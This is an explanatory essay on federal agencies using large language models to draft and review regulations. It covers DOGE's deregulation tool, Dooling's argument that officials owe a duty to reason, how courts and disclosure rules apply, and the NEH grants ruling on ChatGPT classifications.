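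DOGE expected AI to automate research, writing and the analysis of comments, and to save 93% of the usual working hours. Ascher and Lewis, of the policy organisation Governing for Impact, note that the plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review each proposed repeal and a hundredth of a second for each comment. Nobody can read a comment that quickly. If 100,000 rules each needed a separate repeal, the 12-minute reviews would take 20,000 hours, about a year's work for ten people.

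The *Post* reported that DOGE's tool had already helped complete decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections, according to the text reproduced in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. Three employees of the Department of Housing and Urban Development also told the newspaper that AI had recently reviewed regulations there, WJBC reported. But an agency that decides to repeal a rule must normally conduct another rulemaking to do so. Ascher and Lewis wrote that the fate of the proposal was unknown, and that the many repeals DOGE had expected to send to OIRA that autumn had not appeared.

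### When is checking cheaper than doing?

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher 2026) offers a test for deciding among these uses. An agency should not use a model's output if checking it would take at least as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision. Checking that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent is much harder, because the lawyer would have to search for cases the model had missed.

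The last step in Dooling and Febrizio's workflow should pass this test easily, since the official who wrote the outline can compare it with the finished text. Ascher is unsure about comment summaries. If a summary misstates a comment but identifies it, staff can check the original in a minute. If it leaves out an important comment, they may discover this only by reading the whole docket, which is the work they wanted to avoid by using the model.

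Ascher suggests some checks that take less work. An agency could have a model summarise the comments on a past rule and compare the result with what its staff wrote at the time. For a new rule, staff could pick a sample of comments they consider significant and see whether the model's summary covers them.

A random sample would be less helpful here. Suppose staff read 300 random comments out of 50,000 and find that the summary covers every point in them. They can be about 95% confident that it misses points in at most 1% of the comments. But that could still be 500 comments, and one of them might contain the objection that later decides a lawsuit. Ascher's sample of significant comments would catch more of the likely problems, but staff may not think to include an unknown commenter with unexpected evidence.

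A model passes the test more easily if staff also read the comments. It can point to comments they may have overlooked, and they can check each one quickly. This would help agencies miss fewer points, one of the benefits Raso hoped for, but it would not save the labour that DOGE and the Transportation Department wanted to save. Ascher thinks LLMs may be able to help with a lot of substantive work, but is extremely sceptical of plans to automate the vast majority of any rulemaking task. An agency should generate no more than its staff can properly review.

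People miss things too, and senior officials have long relied on summaries by junior staff or contractors. But the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to rules, has said that dependence on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach a decision-maker's duty to consider the comments. Ascher and Lewis think an agency could violate this doctrine by having an LLM respond to comments and then approving the results without independent review, although they say the doctrine's contours are "far from clear". A summary that missed a few minor points would probably not count as severely skewed, but one that consistently left out unions' safety objections might, even if nobody had intended it.

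Officials could also deliberately skew a summary of public comments. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge whether humanities grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate, using fewer than 120 characters for each grant. On the panel GovExec covered, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said officials could just as easily have a model ignore every comment that mentions race. If one of those comments raised a significant objection, the final rule would probably leave it unanswered, and a court could strike the rule down as a result.

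## Where must human judgment stay, and who can check?

In 2023 Dooling and Febrizio left open whether drafting a rule with AI resembles contracting it out. Dooling gave her own answer in *Ghostwriting the Government* (*Marquette Law Review*, 2025), arguing that when the law requires an official to give reasons, no outsider may write them, whether a lobbyist, a contractor or a machine. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions covers software.

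### The duty to reason

Dooling summarised the argument in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*. She wrote this essay for a symposium on AI and the APA that she introduced with Jordan Ascher on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. The argument has four steps:

1. The APA and the case law around it oblige regulators to give written reasons for their rules. Dooling calls this a duty to reason.
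2. Writing is part of how people think and form judgments.
3. Officials who hand over the writing of their reasons therefore hand over part of the reasoning, and breach the duty.
4. Editing someone else's draft does not cure the breach.

The conclusion covers preambles and regulatory analysis, such as the study of a rule's costs and benefits.

Dooling had expected judges to have the strongest obligation to write out their reasons, and was surprised to find that regulators do. Judges often write opinions without being legally required to, and Congress can pass a statute without explaining it. But a court can reject a rule that an agency explains badly, as happened to NHTSA in *State Farm*.

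Dooling's evidence for the link between writing and thinking comes largely from experience. A judge may settle on a view of a case, then discover while writing the opinion that the reasoning doesn't work. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," Dooling wrote. In *Ticking the Boxes*, another essay from the symposium, Aida applies the point to agencies that have already made up their minds. An employee ordered to rebut a comment may develop qualms while drafting the response, but a model told to reject all critical comments is much less likely to resist.

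This supports caution more than a rule without exceptions. Officials also think by arguing in meetings and working through data, and they can copy boilerplate from an old preamble without thinking. Still, a strict rule has a practical advantage, because nobody outside the agency can tell how hard an official thought before approving a draft.

The claim about editing is the strictest part of the argument. Dooling believes busy people are too tempted to accept a draft's framing. In Raso's experiment, for example, an editor could have improved Claude's case for a longer baggage deadline, and even found evidence for it, without asking whether the deadline should have changed.

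Dooling's later argument, which Febrizio did not co-author, also seems to rule out the last step of the 2023 essay's workflow, because officials would choose the reasons but a model would write them.

Other scholars have asked a similar question about officials who decide individual cases. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses thinking as a "non-delegable duty" and warns that AI could give overworked decision-makers both recommendations that are easy to rubber-stamp and the reasons for them.

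### Which uses remain?

Dooling thinks AI has plenty of good uses in government. Her essay lists possible uses, roughly from least to most ambitious. An agency could search for rules that refer to repealed statutes, look for signs of fraud in large datasets, or sort comments by topic. It could ask a model to suggest changes to a preamble that staff had written. Most ambitiously, the model could write the first draft, or write the whole document for publication after a cursory review.

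She raises no particular objection to searching and sorting, but her argument rules out machine-written drafts. Her position on suggested edits to text that people wrote is less clear, since some edits, such as cutting a repeated sentence, leave the reasoning alone, while others, such as adding a new justification, change it.

The usual safeguard for the more ambitious uses is a human in the loop, a person who reviews or approves what an automated system produces. At a July 2025 event, Dooling called this "really, really weak sauce" for some tasks, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump's deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls* (2025). Writing a rule involves a series of value choices, each of which affects the next, and a reviewer who sees only the finished draft has to approve all of them together.

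DOGE's deregulation plan shows how little the phrase can guarantee. The plan promised human involvement but allowed lawyers only 30 minutes for each proposed and final rule. Agreeing with DOGE's tool was the easiest option for staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, who had to justify any disagreement with its recommendations in writing, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*.

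### Would a better model change the answer?

Dooling's duty argument applies however good the model is, because issuing even an excellent preamble would breach the duty if no official did the reasoning. But her other claim, that AI systems cannot make policy decisions that involve values, does depend on what models can do.

Evidence about what AI can do can change. Raso expected later models to get better at weighing comments. Aida thinks AI will probably surpass people at some complex predictions, such as which medicines are too dangerous to sell. She suggests that peer review of the code and benchmark tests might then improve a rule more than public comments would. But Coglianese said at the July 2025 event that AI tools were generally not good at causal judgments, such as whether a regulation is working.

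In *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, their closing essay in Notice & Comment, Dooling and Ascher tried to separate AI's technical limits from its other limits. Some failures are technical and may disappear with further development. In other cases, they wrote, a model can produce words that look like a decision without being able to make the trade-off between values that a decision requires.

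The baggage rule shows why this distinction is difficult. A model might predict better than any official how many bags would arrive within 12 hours. How much delay passengers should tolerate to save airlines money is a question of values, but a model can also recommend an answer to that and give reasons people may find persuasive. If the objection is that the model reasons badly about values, tests could disprove that objection. Better performance would not answer the objection that a model has no authority to choose for the public, but in making that objection Dooling would again be relying on officials' duties.

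### Staff drafts and outsiders

Agency heads already sign text written by their staff, which is a problem for the duty argument. A cabinet secretary may approve a 200-page preamble without having written any of it. If that breached the duty to reason, a great many federal rules would be unlawful.

Dooling replies that a rule is the product of the agency as a whole, so the secretary doesn't have to draft it. She sees a problem when officials sign off on work by outside interests, and she counts AI systems among them. Her essay doesn't explain at length why a model run by the agency's own staff should count as an outside interest.

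One possible reason is that a private company built the model. A former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission predicted at the 2025 event that opponents of a rule would ask who had influenced the model and whether industry had paid for it. But an agency could train its own model, and officials already use commercial search engines without treating the vendor as an author.

Another reason fits Dooling's premises better. At least one person at the agency has worked through the argument when a secretary signs a staff draft, but perhaps nobody has when staff approve a machine's draft. On this view, what matters is whether any official did the reasoning, not who owns the software. An official who checked every step of a machine's draft against the evidence could reasonably claim to have done the reasoning, and only Dooling's view of editing rules that out.

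### A supervised junior employee

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher quotes Dooling's line about writing and thinking but is willing to let models do more. Ascher compares an LLM to a law clerk or junior attorney, whose work can be useful as long as a manager reviews it seriously. In this role, an LLM could research a question, look for weaknesses in a proposal and write prose for a public document. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) also lists drafting legal and policy analyses among the tasks that may suit LLMs.

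Ascher sets these conditions to keep the review from becoming a formality. Reviewers should see the prompts behind a draft, because a leading question can produce the answer its author wanted. Staff should ask important questions more than once, since differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty. Senior staff should give extra review to work that affects a rule's substance. Ascher accepts that officials may still rubber-stamp drafts or lose some of their skills, but argues that senior officials have always had to manage the risks of delegation.

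The disagreement is about timing, because Ascher's approach lets officials do their thinking while reviewing a draft, which Dooling considers too late. The comparison with a junior employee also has limits. An employee is part of the agency and professionally accountable for the work, and a manager can question them about it. A model will answer questions too, but Jones and Ünel warn in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that staff may be unable to confirm that its explanation reflects how it reached the answer.

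Ascher and Lewis proposed minimum standards based on existing law. An agency that relies on an LLM should explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results, as courts already require for mathematical models. Officials must also deliberate, consider significant comments and avoid prejudging the outcome. Courts can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", though Ascher and Lewis know of no challenger who has met that standard. They suggest that AI might change this analysis, because a prompt can leave a model unable to concede an objection.

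These standards would rule out the rubber-stamping in DOGE's plan. Ascher and Lewis leave open how the standards would apply to less aggressive uses of AI, such as a preamble that a model drafted and several officials then reworked.

### Judging the rule on its face

Jones and Ünel, of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, doubt that courts will usually ask who wrote a preamble. They see nothing in the APA that forbids an agency from using AI to gather evidence or even recommend a policy. If the published rule includes an assessment of the evidence and alternatives and coherent answers to significant comments, it will probably survive in court. Without these, a court will strike it down whether or not the agency used AI.

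They still see some legal risk. A judge who already distrusts an agency's explanation might rule against the agency after learning that AI helped write the explanation. Jones and Ünel think an agency would be safer if a model proposed three standards, with the pros and cons of each, and officials chose among them. If officials simply adopted the only standard the model proposed, they might have failed to consider alternatives.

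This is mainly a prediction about courts, while Dooling's argument is about what officials owe the public. Both could be right. Officials who use an AI-written preamble could breach their duty to reason and still win in court because the preamble's reasons look adequate.

### How would a challenger know?

Dooling addresses this problem in *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog. To challenge a rule because AI wrote its preamble, a litigant has to know that AI wrote it. Agencies don't disclose this, so the litigant would have to recognise it from the text, and AI-generated text can go undetected.

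The presumption of regularity makes this silence harder to challenge. Courts assume that officials have done their duties properly unless there is evidence that they have not. Kranz (2025) explains in *When Government Gets It Right* that courts ordinarily trust what an agency tells them about its process, record and reasons, although this trust has come under scrutiny in recent years. Courts also generally review a rule on the record the agency compiled. A challenger therefore needs evidence to overcome the presumption, but the agency holds most of that evidence, including the prompts and early drafts.

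The public has never known which employees worked on a particular rule. Dooling thinks that may have been acceptable when people could reasonably assume that agencies wrote their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI destroys it.

Leaks may sometimes reveal what agencies don't disclose, as when a staff member told ProPublica about the aviation rule. People can also sue for government records. Government Executive reported that the legal organisation Democracy Forward did so in June 2025, seeking records on the administration's use of AI, including any use to rewrite or repeal regulations. But records released after a rule takes effect may come too late for people who wanted to comment on how the agency made it.

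### Asking during the comment period

Members of the public can also ask the agency directly about its use of AI before it issues the final rule. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment that Governing for Impact filed on the Office of Personnel Management's "Schedule Policy/Career" proposal, which concerned job protections for some career officials. The group asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product it had used, what the prompts and outputs were, how staff had checked the results, and whether anyone outside the agency had been involved.

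Ascher bases such requests on an established reading of the APA, under which agencies must disclose the critical facts behind a proposal and explain the assumptions in any computer model they use. This reading fits a model that estimates how many deaths a safety rule would prevent better than one that only puts officials' reasons into words. Commenters would need to know how the first model worked to criticise its estimate, but they could criticise the officials' reasons without knowing whether a model wrote them.

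Ascher acknowledges that the disclosure requirement may not cover every use, but argues that an agency probably has to give a reasoned response when a comment makes legal or policy arguments for disclosure. But that response may not come until the final rule. An agency could also truthfully answer that it had not used AI in the proposal, then use it for the final preamble after the comment period closed.

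Litigation over disclosure could also backfire. In the symposium, Adam Crews warned that a challenge relying on *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus*, a 1973 decision supporting disclosure, might lead a court to overturn that decision. The APA's text doesn't plainly state the broader disclosure duty, and judges now pay closer attention to the text. Crews would give agencies time to develop customs for using AI, but Dooling and Ascher worry about what happens if those customs are bad.

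A specific disclosure requirement would avoid some of this uncertainty. Aida proposes requiring agencies to say when they use AI in notice and comment, and perhaps to publish the models and prompts. Jones and Ünel would also have agencies invite comment on which model they chose and how officials reviewed its output.

### Inventories and the "high-impact" label

Federal agencies already publish some information about their AI. OMB's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence community, to update their inventories of AI uses at least once a year and post a public version. The Treasury, for example, has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles*. An entry like this shows that an agency has a drafting tool, but not which preambles the tool helped to write.

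The same memo requires stricter safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control and decisions on benefits. The list doesn't include rulemaking, but it isn't exhaustive.

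Whether rule drafting qualifies therefore depends on how much the agency relied on the model. Setting a crash-safety standard mainly because a model recommended it would probably qualify, but having a model write the preamble for a standard that officials had already chosen probably would not. Human approval alone doesn't exempt a use from the label. But an agency could argue that its officials made the decision and the model only wrote up the reasons, though Dooling rejects that separation between writing and reasoning.

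Where the label applies, an agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would seriously impede critical operations. The Federation of American Scientists says the memo is more flexible than the Biden administration's version and leaves more to each agency.

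### What can an agency demand from a vendor?

An agency can disclose only what it knows about a model, and the vendor may keep much about the model private. In *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue that federal purchasing rules make this problem worse. Agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a fast route for commercial products that limits special terms. Those limits make it hard to require a vendor to reveal its training data or audit logs.

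OMB's separate memo on buying AI, M-25-22, directs agencies and binds vendors only if an agency puts its requirements into a contract. In March 2026 GSA proposed a clause that would bind vendors directly on matters such as control of data and ideological bias. Technology companies objected that the clause was vague and threatened their intellectual property. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use Part 15 instead, which lets them negotiate terms on training and auditing, though purchases would take longer.

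Dooling and Febrizio also claim that agencies generally can't buy a model under Part 12 and still comply with the APA. That claim is too strong if Jones and Ünel are right that courts will judge the published rule on its face. Training data would also reveal little about why a model recommended a particular repeal. The prompts, outputs and successive drafts would be more useful to a court, and an agency could save those itself.

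### The nearest court ruling

No court appears to have decided whether a regulation is unlawful because AI drafted it. The closest ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (May 2026), concerned humanities grants that DOGE used ChatGPT to classify. The government terminated more than 1,400 grants. According to Bloomberg (2026), a former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined "DEI" in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

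The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT only provided context and had not tainted the decisions. The court rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. It held that ChatGPT's classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" and that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection.

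The case helps challengers because an agency that adopts a model's reasons may not be able to blame the model for them. But an agency could also use the case against Dooling, by arguing that if ChatGPT is the government's tool and not an independent actor, as the court held, then the reasons in an AI-written preamble are the agency's own. The ruling did not decide whether officials had satisfied a duty to reason under the APA. The challengers in this case also had the prompts and outputs, which someone contesting an AI-written preamble would usually have to obtain first.
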